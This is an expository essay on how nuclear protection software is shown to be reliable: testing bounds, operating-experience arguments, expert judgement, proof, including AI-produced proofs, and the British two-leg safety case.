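Suppose a program starts with 10 faults and goes through 5,000 representative tests, with a repair after each failure. Its expected pfd is then at most about 1 in 1,360. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 36,800 tests. If the program started with 100 faults, which is plausible for 100,000 lines of code, the bound after 5,000 tests would be about 1 in 136.

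*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, no two faults cause failure on the same input, removing one fault leaves the others' failure rates unchanged, and engineers notice and correctly repair every fault the first time it causes a failure. If it takes d failures to get a fault repaired, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). N does not include faults introduced by repairs, so these can push the failure rate above the bound.

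The bound is also on an average, which makes it weaker than a bound at 99% confidence. With one initial fault and 5,000 tests, the bound is about 1 in 13,600. But a fault that affects 4 in 5,000 demands has about a 2% chance of surviving those tests, and would leave the program with a pfd of 1 in 1,250.

The formula is attractive for protection software because it can be used without any observed failures. It needs an estimate of N, the number of faults, and any error in N produces a proportional error in the bound. The expected number of faults is enough, since Bishop and Bloomfield show that using it errs on the cautious side. Testing time still limits what the formula can show, because halving the bound takes twice as much testing.

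### Too few failures, and one repair too many

Ordinary growth models need failures, and good protection software produces few. Karanta notes that neither the models nor the usual checks on their accuracy can use a record with no failures. Kim and colleagues got no results from their example until the 22nd failure. They think a model needs at least 20 failures, and doubt that safety software can be relied on to produce that many during development and testing. A program with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 would take about 200,000 tests to fail 20 times, over four times the number of failure-free tests needed to support that pfd at 99% confidence. Earlier versions fail more often, but a claim based on their failures depends on the trend of improvement continuing. *A Software Reliability Estimation Method to Nuclear Safety Software* (Park and Jang, 2014) nevertheless proposes a method based on a growth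 model.

Littlewood thinks the last repair is a more serious problem for safety-critical software than the shortage of data. Most growth models treat repairs as perfect or average out the bad ones, but the earlier record puts no limit on the damage a bad repair can do. Analysts could in principle count how many past repairs had introduced new faults. If one in twenty had, they could be only 95% sure that the latest repair had not, which is too low for a claim at 99% confidence. The only good way to gain that confidence is to see the repaired program run for a long time without failing.

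How long a program must run without failure after a repair is in dispute. Littlewood and Wright studied the question after discussions about a reactor protection system, evidently the one at Sizewell B. Its owner had volunteered the 5,000-demand test separately from licensing, which probably explains why the assessors there did not rely on it. Statistically, a program that failed once could still support the claim after a longer test, even if the fault were never fixed. Littlewood and Wright considered that unacceptable, since no regulator would license a system with a known fault. By their account, the regulator counts only failure-free running since the last repair as test evidence in the system's favour.

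On that view the count goes back to zero, but under Littlewood and Wright's own rule every earlier test and failure still counts. For a claim of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, the total number of tests required rises from about 6,600 with one failure to 8,402 with two and 18,778 with nine. A program that fails on test 1,200 and again 2,500 tests later must then pass another 4,702 to reach 8,402.

Their rule is stricter than a fresh start if the first failure comes before test 2,033, and more lenient if it comes later. The lenient case is the worrying one because a faulty repair is more likely to pass. If the failure comes at the end of the original trial and the repair introduces a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 demands, the program has a 13% chance of passing the 2,033 further tests, compared with 1% in a full new trial.

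Requiring whichever test is longer would guard against both an unpromising record and a bad repair.

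## Operating experience of devices already in use

The best evidence for a repaired program is a long period of use without a failure, and a widely sold commercial device may already have such a record from its combined use by thousands of customers. Nuclear plants buy many smart devices (devices that contain software), such as pressure transmitters, relays, valve controllers and backup power supplies. The buyer can usually set ranges and alarm thresholds but cannot change what the device does.

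Plants often have little choice but to use smart sensors, because conventional ones are becoming unavailable, according to the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software. Smart replacements also measure more accurately and filter out noise better, as Guerra, Butler and George note in *Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device*. A plant may install one without realising it, because a smart instrument can look exactly like the conventional one it replaces, as R. T. Pearce, an engineer at the nuclear company Sellafield Ltd, warned in *Nuclear Engineering International*.

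The software in these devices can be large. One smart sensor that the nuclear industry analysed had 16,000 lines of code for its sensor functions and another 100,000 for digital communications. Makers rarely let buyers read such code, because it is valuable intellectual property and an inspection takes up their time and may expose flaws. Nuclear plants buy too few units to have much influence over them. For older products, the development records may no longer exist. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification* (Guerra and Sheridan, 2014) describes instruments whose makers have lost documents and whose developers have left.

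A maker in this position can still count the units it has sold and the units customers have returned. These figures cost little to produce and reveal no trade secrets. A safety argument based on such a record is called a proven-in-use argument.

### Hours and demands

Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 trip units, and all have been in use for five years with no reported failure. That is 10,000 × 5 × 8,760, or about 438 million device-hours. For failures that can happen at any moment, the usual formula gives a failure rate below about one per 95 million hours at 99% confidence.

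But a trip unit only has to trip when a demand occurs. If each unit meets a demand once in ten years, the 50,000 years of service include only 5,000 demands. They support a pfd bound of about 1 in 1,086 at 99% confidence, the same as the 5,000 simulated demands at Sizewell B. If demands come once in a hundred years, the record includes 500 demands and the bound is 1 in 109. The maker usually does not know which demand rate is closer to the truth.

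Operating hours are more informative about functions that a device performs all the time. A pressure transmitter measures continuously, and if its reading sticks, operators may notice that it disagrees with neighbouring transmitters. But years of steady readings provide little evidence about how the transmitter will follow a pressure that rises sharply in two seconds.

### What must be true of the record

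Even the bound of 1 in 1,086 requires that all the units were in service, ran the same software as the unit on offer, and had every failure reported. Changing one of these assumptions at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Equivalent number of demands | Bound on the pfd at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 1 in 1,086 |
| 3,000 of the units are in storerooms | 3,500 | 1 in 760 |
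| Customers report half of all failures | 2,500 | 1 in 543 |
| Customers report a tenth of all failures | 500 | 1 in 109 |
| Only 2,000 units, each with two years of use, run the current software | 400 | 1 in 87 |

The rows on reporting assume that failures go unreported at random. If one kind of failure always goes unreported, perhaps because customers blame the wiring, the reports put no bound on how often it occurs. The same is true in testing of a kind of failure that an imperfect oracle always misses.

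Manufacturers' failure data are an especially weak guide to software reliability. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026) reviews a Norwegian handbook of failure rates for offshore control equipment. The handbook states that manufacturers' data leave out systematic failures, such as those caused by design flaws, and all software faults are systematic.

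The same review describes a search of 86,682 American aviation incident reports, which found 67 that involved computers. Over 336 million hours of service, that is about one failure per 5 million hours. Reporting was voluntary, so the true failure rate is probably higher. The figure is therefore a lower bound, but a safety case needs an upper bound.

Even careful reporting doesn't show how many devices are in use. The American nuclear industry's database contains 636 events from 1997 to 2023 that analysts provisionally classed as digital equipment failures. The annual count fell from 57 in 2001 to two in 2023. Digital equipment may have become more reliable, but according to the NRC report, the counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many digital systems the plants had installed.

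Operating more units does not reveal faults that appear only after a unit has run for a long time. For example, a 32-bit count of tenths of a second overflows after about 13.6 years, and none of the 10,000 trip units has run that long.

The way people use a device can also change, even if the device does not. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, discuss the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so early experience would have made the machine look safer than it later proved.

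Schäbe and Braband estimate that the Therac-25 had about 50,000 operating hours before the first accident, apparently counting each treatment as an hour. A proven-in-use argument for even the lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, would have required about 300,000 hours, so the device had too few to support one.

Their other example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996. Its designers had reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 and cut back on testing because of the unit's record. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and a number in the software went out of range. The main and backup computers both crashed because they shared the fault. More flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem, because Ariane 4 did not gain horizontal speed as quickly.

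### Entering hours in the IEC 61508 table

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical attempt to "put in the numbers" from an operating record. A client wants to run a SIL 3 function on a commercial operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function. The table requires 46 million hours at 99% confidence. Ladkin points out that, according to the annex containing the table, the approach is particularly appropriate for operating systems.

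An operating system's behaviour depends on what has happened since it started. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore treat a complete run, from start-up to shutdown, as the only plausible independent trial. If each run lasts a year, 100 million hours of operation contain only about 11,400 trials. Each run also has a long sequence of inputs that has probably never occurred before. They argue that the same sequences would have to occur in the new use, and see no practical way to show that they will.

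This last requirement is too strict, because a random sample never contains everything that can happen. The simulated demands at Sizewell B had to come from the same population as future demands, but they did not have to match them exactly. The client likewise has to show that earlier customers' use and the new use come from one population.

Ladkin and Littlewood's example of a maintenance mode shows how hard this can be. Some critical software has a mode that lets technicians see its internal data, and in that mode it routinely fails to do its normal job. The developers know the combination of inputs that switches the mode on, but the buyer may not. The operating history usually leaves out maintenance sessions because nobody regards them as normal use.

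Suppose the same combination sometimes arises by chance in the buyer's plant. The inputs match the recorded history in every other respect, but the software fails whenever the combination appears. If it appears in 1 in 500 demands, the pfd is at least 1 in 500, however many hours the software ran elsewhere without failing.

Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that past and future inputs must have identical distributions, not just similar ones. This is stricter than necessary if past and future inputs contain the same kinds of demand in somewhat different proportions. In that case, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula for tests run in the wrong proportions gives the amount by which the bound weakens. The formula does not help if the operating record is missing a kind of demand that will occur in future.

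Schäbe and Braband, who work for the testing company TÜV Rheinland and for Siemens, think such arguments have made the requirements too restrictive. They treat each fault as a separate source of failures with its own irregular timing. A theorem that Grigelionis published in 1963 shows that if there are many such sources, each rare and independent of the others, their combined failures come close to a Poisson process. The rates add up, so fifty faults that each cause a failure once in 10,000 years will together cause about one every 200 years, whatever the timing of each fault's failures.

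The theorem makes the formula for continuous operation easier to justify, because nobody has to show that each fault behaves like a Poisson process. The operating record must still be representative. Schäbe and Braband require random influences from outside, a stable and typical environment, and logs of every failure and of when each unit was in use. They also say that correcting a device's software usually makes it a different device. They disagree with Ladkin and Littlewood mainly over whether the old and new environments must be identical or only similar, and the theorem cannot determine how similar they need to be.

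### How British plants justify a smart device

British operators treat a device's sales record as supporting evidence at most. According to Pearce, the regulator raised the subject of smart instruments with them in 1999, and they agreed on an approach in 2006. The operator examines how the maker developed the device and separately arranges independent checks of the finished product. British regulators expect this two-part argument for any safety software.

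For the first part, a group of operators developed a questionnaire called EMPHASIS. It has more than 300 questions, based on IEC 61508, about quality management, hardware and software. Higher safety integrity levels require more techniques. The maker answers each question and supplies evidence. Assessors then usually visit to inspect the evidence and talk to the developers.

Pearce expected gaps, because few instrument makers could show that they had followed IEC 61508. The remedy depends on the gap. A maker without formal version control must introduce it. If nobody can show that the tests cover all the requirements, the maker must trace each requirement to a test and justify any omissions. If the design documents are missing but the source code is available, the plant operator can analyse the code to work out what it does.

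ONR grades its expectations by safety class, with Class 1 the most important. Its guide gives this example of a graded approach, which it does not treat as a fixed rule:

| Class | Development standard | Examples of independent checks | If the source code is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | SIL 1 | Type and commissioning tests, maintenance records, prior use, hardware failure analysis | May be acceptable with a wider range of other checks |
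| 2 | SIL 2 | The same, plus certification, and review and analysis of the source code | Statistical testing may be appropriate after all reasonable attempts to get the code |
| 1 | SIL 3 | The same, plus statistical testing and independent reviews of functional safety and software tools | No alternative given |

Prior use appears as evidence at every class, but always alongside other checks, and the data must come from "reputable sources". An operator may assess a device once for use in many places, but must then state its limits and show that it suits each application.

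Parkes, an ONR inspector, explained in *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK* (2022) that a test house's certificate may also support the case for a device with a modest safety role. The operator must still examine the evidence behind the certificate and decide whether it applies to the plant. Obtaining that evidence often requires a non-disclosure agreement.

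The international task force recommends a similar order of preference for devices that need a pfd of 1 in 100. The best option is to obtain the source code and analyse it. If the maker refuses, the operator should document its attempts to obtain the code, show that no conventional or already justified device is available, and run statistical tests. The last resort is to combine different instruments, each with a weaker claim, and argue that they will not fail together. For a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the task force expects analysis of the source code and circuits.

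### Published assessments

Customers have installed about 8 million Rosemount 3051 pressure transmitters since the device came out in 1988. *Emphasis Class 1 and Class 2 Assessment of Rosemount Pressure and Temperature Transmitters* (Saopraseuth, Wienhold and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the first smart device to complete a full EMPHASIS assessment at SIL 3 in Britain. Those units span four updates, but the assessors examined only the latest version, which dated from 2012.

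The assessment relied on development records rather than sales. The maker answered the full questionnaire, provided over 150 documents and hosted the assessors for seven days, during which they also examined a temperature transmitter. The records showed more than 230 peer reviews of the pressure transmitter's software architecture alone. The assessment gave a rating of SIL 3, or SIL 2 in an arrangement where a single hardware fault could defeat the safety function. British operators were still checking the assessment when the paper was published.

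Guerra and colleagues describe a pilot study of another temperature transmitter, the Moore Industries STZ, for a reactor design then proposed for Wylfa and Oldbury. After a three-day visit, the assessors found a few gaps in the development process, all of which seemed feasible to close. They also had the source code, which they checked for common coding errors. They ran tests on a simulator and on the device, and proved mathematically that one fairly complex function met its specification.

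The assessors concentrated the most demanding checks on the temperature measurement and excluded one communications feature, since the maker advised against using it while the device performed a safety function. Limiting the checks in this way is valid only if the other features cannot interfere with the measurement, so the assessors analysed the code for interference. They did only enough of each check to show that the method was workable, so the study did not justify using the device in a reactor.

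In both cases the makers cooperated fully and prepared well, so these cases are a poor guide to how often buyers succeed. Pearce reported that suppliers resisted strongly at first because they worried about trade secrets, costs and damage to their own safety claims. A project could take up to a year, most of it spent getting the supplier to agree in principle. The assessment itself usually took five days. Many suppliers later sought assessments because these helped them sell more.

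Pearce put the cost of assessing an instrument at £50,000 to £100,000, and site managers objected that this was out of proportion to the purchase price. He replied that the cost should be compared with the harm a failed instrument could cause, and that one assessment can cover the same model in many places. But installing one model throughout a plant increases the risk that a single fault will disable several systems. Buying from two suppliers may not prevent this, because their instruments can contain the same components and software.

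Delay can itself be a safety problem if an obsolete instrument breaks and only a smart replacement is available. Pearce says engineers may then justify using the smart device for a limited time while they complete the assessment.

Kuball reports significant gaps in the EMPHASIS assessment of EDF's speed drives for gas circulator motors, because the maker had not followed the IEC 61508 development process. EDF also used the drives in a non-standard way, so other customers' experience had limited relevance. Engineers tested many ways of starting the motors, including restarting them while they were still spinning at different speeds. The drives passed, and the results supported their installation. EDF treated the results as evidence about plausible situations at the plant and did not derive a pfd from them.

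### How much weight field data deserve

The international regulators' common position, which their task force revised in 2026, allows operating experience to count in the same way as factory or site tests, but not as evidence of good design. The functions in use and the ranges and rates of the inputs must be demonstrably the same as in the installations where the experience was recorded. The operator must also show that the data omit no fault significant to safety.

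Even then, the task force considers operating experience alone insufficient, including for systems less critical than reactor protection. It generally gives no credit for use outside safety applications unless very stringent conditions are met. That policy probably excludes much of the sales record of an ordinary industrial transmitter.

There is a good case for being less strict, because real service includes odd combinations of events that no tester would think of, and because a requirement for modern development records can favour a new product with good paperwork over an old one that has worked well for decades. Guerra and Sheridan accept extensive field experience as alternative evidence where the safety role is limited, such as a required pfd of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Schäbe and Braband want standards to set minimum requirements for proven-in-use arguments and leave assessors to check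 that each case meets them.

The strength of this case depends on how demanding the minimum is. Schäbe and Braband cite the railway standard EN 50129, which recommends a million hours of operation, along with other conditions, as a way to show high confidence at SIL 3 and SIL 4. On its own, a million failure-free hours supports a rate of about one failure in 217,000 hours at 99% confidence. That rate meets only SIL 1, and SIL 3 would require at least 46 times as many hours.

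Plants also test their protection equipment regularly, which adds demands to the record. If customers tested each of the 10,000 trip units once a year, five years would provide 50,000 trials. But technicians usually repeat much the same test each time, so the results would be good evidence that the unit trips when someone slowly raises a test signal past the limit, and much weaker evidence that it would trip during a fast transient with a faulty sensor.

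Guerra and Sheridan add that even a modest claim requires the maker to have kept control of its versions. Otherwise, nobody can tell which software produced the good record, and the same doubt extends to test results and code analysis. Failure reports remain useful even then. A buyer can learn what to look for in the version on offer from a single well-documented software failure at another customer's site, even if nobody knows how many units were in service.

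## Expert judgement, proof and the chance that software has no faults

Someone has to decide how much to trust a sales record, a set of tests or a review of the code. This is true even of a long failure-free trial, because its 99% confidence holds only if the tests are representative and the oracle detects every failure. An engineer who is 95% sure of those two conditions can justify only about 94% confidence in the result (0.95 × 0.99).

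Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) use Sizewell B as their main example in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. By their account, the plant got its licence before the representative tests that support the software's probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000. It was unclear how confident the assessors were in that figure, or how confident the regulator needed them to be.

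Bishop and colleagues say it is well known that experts struggle to state even one or two points of their belief about a pfd and are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of a distribution. Bishop and colleagues give no error rates, which would be very hard to collect for protection software. Suppose assessors say of many systems that they are 99.9% sure each one meets its target. By the same rule that applies to tests, it would take about 3,000 such judgements, all correct, to show at 95% confidence that the assessors are wrong no more than once in 1,000 times. Each judgement would have to be about a system whose true pfd later became known. A perfect record on 100 systems would show only that the error rate is below about 3%.

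### From a belief to a failure probability

Bishop and colleagues noticed an informal argument in the Sizewell B discussions. It was roughly that if we are fairly confident the pfd is below 1 in 10,000, we can treat a weaker claim of 1 in 1,000 as true. They worked out when this is justified.

Suppose an expert is 1 − x sure that the pfd is no higher than y, and will say nothing more. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement. In the most pessimistic one, the pfd is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system fails on every demand if the expert is wrong. Then

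probability of failure on a random demand ≤ y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

The doubt x and the claim y have the same weight in this formula, so the result can never be lower than the doubt. An expert who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 must accept a failure probability of up to 0.0101, or about 1 in 99. If the expert is instead 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in a million, this limit improves only to 1 in 100.

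To support a claim of 1 in 1,000 from a belief in 1 in 10,000, the expert's doubt x can be at most 0.0009, so the expert must be about 99.91% confident in that belief. The informal argument is therefore valid only if the expert is more certain than any track record could justify.

### How tests improve the bound

The bound is this pessimistic because it allows for a system that never works, a possibility that a single passed test rules out. In conservative Bayesian inference, analysts consider every set of beliefs that fits what the expert said, update each one on the test results, and keep the most pessimistic conclusion.

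After n passes, the worst case puts the expert's doubt on a pfd about 1/n above y. If the pfd were much higher, the tests would probably have revealed it, and if it were only slightly above y, it would do little harm. When x is small, the exact formula is close to

bound ≈ y + x / (e × n)

The constant e appears here for the same reason as in Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound.

In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, the expert is 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 2,000. Before any tests, the bound is 0.010495, or about 1 in 95. After the software passes 50 tests, the bound falls to 0.000573, or about 1 in 1,750.

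It seems too good to be true that 50 tests could achieve so much, and the expert's belief does most of the work. The same method gives these bounds for experts who differ only in how sure they are that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000:

| Confidence before testing | No tests | 4 passes | 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 1,080 | 1 in 9,930 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 9,270 |
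| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 6,420 |

A long trial protects well against overconfident experts, but a short one gives almost no protection. If an expert claims 99% confidence but should have claimed 50%, the answer is too optimistic by a factor of more than 60 after four tests, and by a factor of about 1.5 after 5,000.

The expert must also form the belief without using the test results, or the same evidence is counted twice. These figures apply only to the next demand. The beliefs that give the worst result for one demand generally do not give the worst result for surviving the next thousand, so analysts have to repeat the calculation for each question.

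### The chance that there are no faults

However many tests the system passes, the bound never falls below y, because the expert has said nothing about lower values. The expert could also state a confidence in a second, much lower pfd, but experts are bad at this kind of tail estimate. Bishop and colleagues prefer to ask the expert for the chance that the software has no faults.

The probability of perfection is the degree of belief that the software contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. For example, an engineer who is 70% sure that a program has no such fault gives it a probability of perfection of 0.7. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable judging that a simple, carefully verified system may be completely correct than judging that a complex system has faults but an extremely low probability of failure on demand.

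Test results support a stronger reliability claim if an expert has even moderate confidence that the software has no faults. Suppose the expert gives a 50% chance of no faults and makes no claim about how likely the software is to fail if it has them. After 5,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 18,000. With a 90% chance of no faults it is about 1 in 127,000, and with 10% about 1 in 4,500. The uniform prior gives about 1 in 5,000 for the same tests.

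These figures place the remaining belief at whatever pfd gives the worst result. Bishop and colleagues instead keep most of it at y. Once there are many more than 1/y tests, y is no longer the worst case, because a system with a lower pfd is more likely to have passed them all. For y = 1 in 2,000, a 50% belief in perfection and 5,000 passes, their formula gives about 1 in 26,000, compared with 1 in 18,000 in the worst case.

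Confidence that the software has no faults also supports claims about long periods of service. If there is a 90% chance that the software has no faults, there is at least a 90% chance that no software fault will cause it to fail during the life of the plant, however many demands occur.

Static analysis and proof give more direct evidence about the probability of perfection than about the pfd. A proof covers every input within its scope, including inputs from plant faults too rare to appear in any random sample, and it needs no operational profile. But if the analysts cannot complete the proof, they learn little about how often the program would fail.

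### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Sizewell B's combined figure of 1 in 10 million depends on its two systems failing independently. Littlewood worked on the assessment of that plant in the early 1990s, and the experience led to a different way of combining two systems. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A and a very simple channel B, either of which can shut the reactor down. A's pfd is pA, and pB is the probability that B is not perfect.

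The two can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. Then

probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

The corresponding formula for two fallible channels has an extra term for how far the same demands are difficult for both. This term disappears here because whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand. If pA and pB are known, A's failure on a particular demand provides no information about whether B contains a fault.

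If channel A has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that channel B is imperfect, the product is 1 in 100,000. This result holds only if "perfect" means that B does everything the plant needs from it, not just that it meets a detailed specification, and if the channels share almost no equipment. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware breakdowns, which need a separate allowance.

In practice, assessors do not know pA and pB, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. Suppose one company built both channels, and assessors are 90% sure it was careful. If it was careful, pA is 1 in 10,000 and pB is 1 in 1,000. If it was careless, they are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The averages are about 1 in 920 for pA and 1 in 92 for pB, and multiplying them gives about 1 in 84,000. The correct answer is about 1 in 10,000, which comes from multiplying pA by pB within each case and then taking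 the weighted average of the results.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is a cause common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They add a probability C that a common cause defeats both, and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value, which makes the total in their example about 1 in 50,000. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, takes B's chance of imperfection as 1 in 1,000, which gives about 1 in 91,000. A tenfold improvement in B therefore cuts the total by less than half. If pA and pB were both 1 in 10,000, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times weaker than the figure for Sizewell B. C is also meant to cover any other link between the beliefs, but in the example of the careless company, that link alone adds about 9 in 100,000, nine times the suggested C.

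Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, avoid assuming that the beliefs are independent. Their rule, as Littlewood and Rushby summarise it, is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. If assessors are 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure that pB is, they can be 85% sure that the system's pfd is below 1 in 100 million. But a risk model needs a single failure probability, and by the x + y − xy bound, 85% confidence on its own supports a failure probability of only about 0.15.

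Other extensions relax the assumptions about the channels. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", a pfd too small to make a practical difference. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (Burns and Littlewood) extends the result to systems that run continuously, using A's failure rate instead of its pfd.

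### Cheaper proof

Proof used to be too expensive for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

The libraries belong to a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Claude turned these tests into statements to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 test programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации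 существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

So proof can find faults that very large numbers of tests do not, and the resources it needs would suit a small protection program. But the absence of crashes is a weak property for this purpose, because a program could run without crashing and still never trip the reactor. The limit on input size also matters, because protection software reads its sensors for months. If each of the 235 inputs of the Idaho loop system were four bytes, the system would read 64 megabytes in about six hours.

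Google DeepMind has since proved properties closer to what a safety case needs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved that the software behind the Signal messaging protocol provides the intended secrecy and authentication. A program called a proof checker has verified the proofs, which are about 6.5 million lines long. People have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which state what the software should do and how the processor behaves.

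Both projects proved facts about machine code, so a compiler mistake like the one at Sizewell B cannot invalidate the result. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar proof for x86, a processor family that is much more widely used but harder to model.

### What a proof leaves open

Suppose assessors put the chance of a coding fault in a simple channel at 10%, a wrong specification at 2%, a compiler mistake at 0.5%, and a flaw in the proof checker or the model of the processor at 0.1%. The chance that the channel has any of these faults is then at most 12.6%. A proof about the machine code removes the coding and compiler faults, leaving at most 2.1%, nearly all of it from the specification. These percentages are invented, but at Sizewell B the MALPAS analysts' comments required about five times as many changes to the requirements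 and specification as to the code.

More proof of the same kind would not reduce the 2.1% much. If channel A follows the same wrong requirement, the fault belongs in C, which limits the two-channel claim.

Easier proof may even make the specification a bigger worry, if AI writes that too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, review several studies of this problem. In one, AI-written models of real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. In another, an AI agent put 89.5% of a set of mathematical statements into a form the computer accepted, but only 60.5% kept their original meaning.

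A theorem can also be true but useless because its assumptions can never all hold. One AI tool had to formalise the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct answer is 45). It made x a whole number, and since no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false step became provable. A proof that the reactor trips whenever the pressure is too high and some impossible condition also holds would be useless for the same reason.

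Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because a small, verified checker will reject any invalid proof. This is mostly right, but the software around the checker can also have faults. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a tiny bogus proof that Lean, a widely used checker, marked as correct. The cause was a fault in how Lean handled text, not in its core logic, and Lean's developers have fixed it. Running a second, independently written checker on the same proof would be an easy precaution.

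The processor can also differ from the model. Burns and Littlewood mention a system from 1993 whose processor handbook gave the wrong delay for one instruction, so any timing analysis based on the handbook relied on a wrong figure.

They also describe a flawed proof, published in 1994, of a method for checking that messages on a car's internal network always arrive on time. Engineers used the method on at least 20 million cars before others found in 2007 that it could give unsafe answers. It was possible to show that the systems had enough margin to prevent any message from being late. But for 13 years, experts would have given the method a high probability of being right.

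Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that even famous verified systems had bugs despite extensive expert review. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to state which properties they have proved and what they had to trust. A safety case would need such a list anyway, since each item is a reason the software might be imperfect.

### Where a probability of perfection could come from

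Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating a program as a random pick from all the programs that the same task and development process might have produced. The probability of imperfection is then the share of those programs that contain a relevant fault. Showing with 99% confidence that this share is below 1 in 100 would require 459 comparable programs, all known to be perfect. Even one such program would be hard to find, because no amount of failure-free use proves that a program is perfect.

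The published figures are therefore judgements. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing them. Burns and Littlewood think it reasonable to put the chance that a simple, well-analysed channel ever misses a deadline below 1 in 1,000. They list ways the claim could be wrong, such as a bad hardware model, a flawed theory, a faulty tool or an engineer's mistake, and explain how to guard against each. They accept that the final number is subjective, but a critic can at least see which beliefs went into it.

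A 1 in 100 chance that a very simple channel has a fault is much easier to defend than 1 in 10,000, because it needs only 99% confidence that the channel has none. It is still useful, because it reduces a pfd of 1 in 1,000 for the complex channel to 1 in 100,000 for the two channels together, before allowing for common causes.

If AI systems prove properties of thousands of programs, researchers could count how many programs later violate the properties supposedly proved, which might eventually provide the missing experience. If Claude's 239 test programs were independent cases and none ever crashed within the stated limits, they would support a failure rate for such proofs below about 1 in 52 at 99% confidence. The cases are not independent, though, because one mistake in the processor model could invalidate all the proofs. Crashes are also easy to recognise, whereas a wrong trip limit in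 a verified protection system might go unnoticed until a trip was needed.

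## Combining evidence: two-leg safety arguments and Bayesian networks

Every kind of evidence for a low pfd has a weak point. A proof may use the wrong specification, an oracle may miss failures, and a sales record may omit some failures. Safety cases for protection software therefore combine several kinds of evidence, and somebody has to decide how much confidence the combination deserves.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software wants evidence about the finished product, the development process and the developers' competence. It expects the operator and the regulator to agree at the start of a project what evidence the operator will produce and what each piece will contribute. British practice is to sort the evidence into two "legs", production excellence and independent confidence building. Principle ESS.27 of ONR's safety assessment principles describes both.

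### The British procedure

ESS.27 applies when a system's reliability depends significantly on software. To demonstrate production excellence, the operator must show that the supplier followed current technical standards, had a modern quality management system and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system must check it against its specification before installation. The system then undergoes more tests on site, devised by people who had no part in specifying, designing or making it.

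In independent confidence building, a team with no ties to the supplier analyses the final software, examines how the supplier designed and produced it, and assesses the supplier's tests. Where practicable, the team uses different methods from the supplier's, because the same methods would tend to miss the same faults. Statistical testing can count towards either leg. If the supplier has done it, the independent team need not repeat it but must judge whether it was adequate. For the most important systems, other qualified people then judge whether the team chose a good enough set of checks.

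Suppliers' records often have gaps, which the operator fills with compensating activities aimed at the particular weakness. If a supplier never analysed its source code, the operator can commission an analysis, but that analysis then belongs to the case for production excellence. If the operator also wants static analysis as an independent check, it needs a sufficiently different one, for example with another tool, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

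ONR allows strong evidence in one leg to reduce what it expects in the other, but insists that both be sound. Both matter because the same independent checks can leave very different numbers of faults, depending on how well the supplier worked. Suppose a careful supplier leaves one fault in a program on average, a careless one leaves 20, and the checks find 90% of faults. After the checks and repairs, the careful supplier's program has 0.1 faults on average and the careless supplier's has two.

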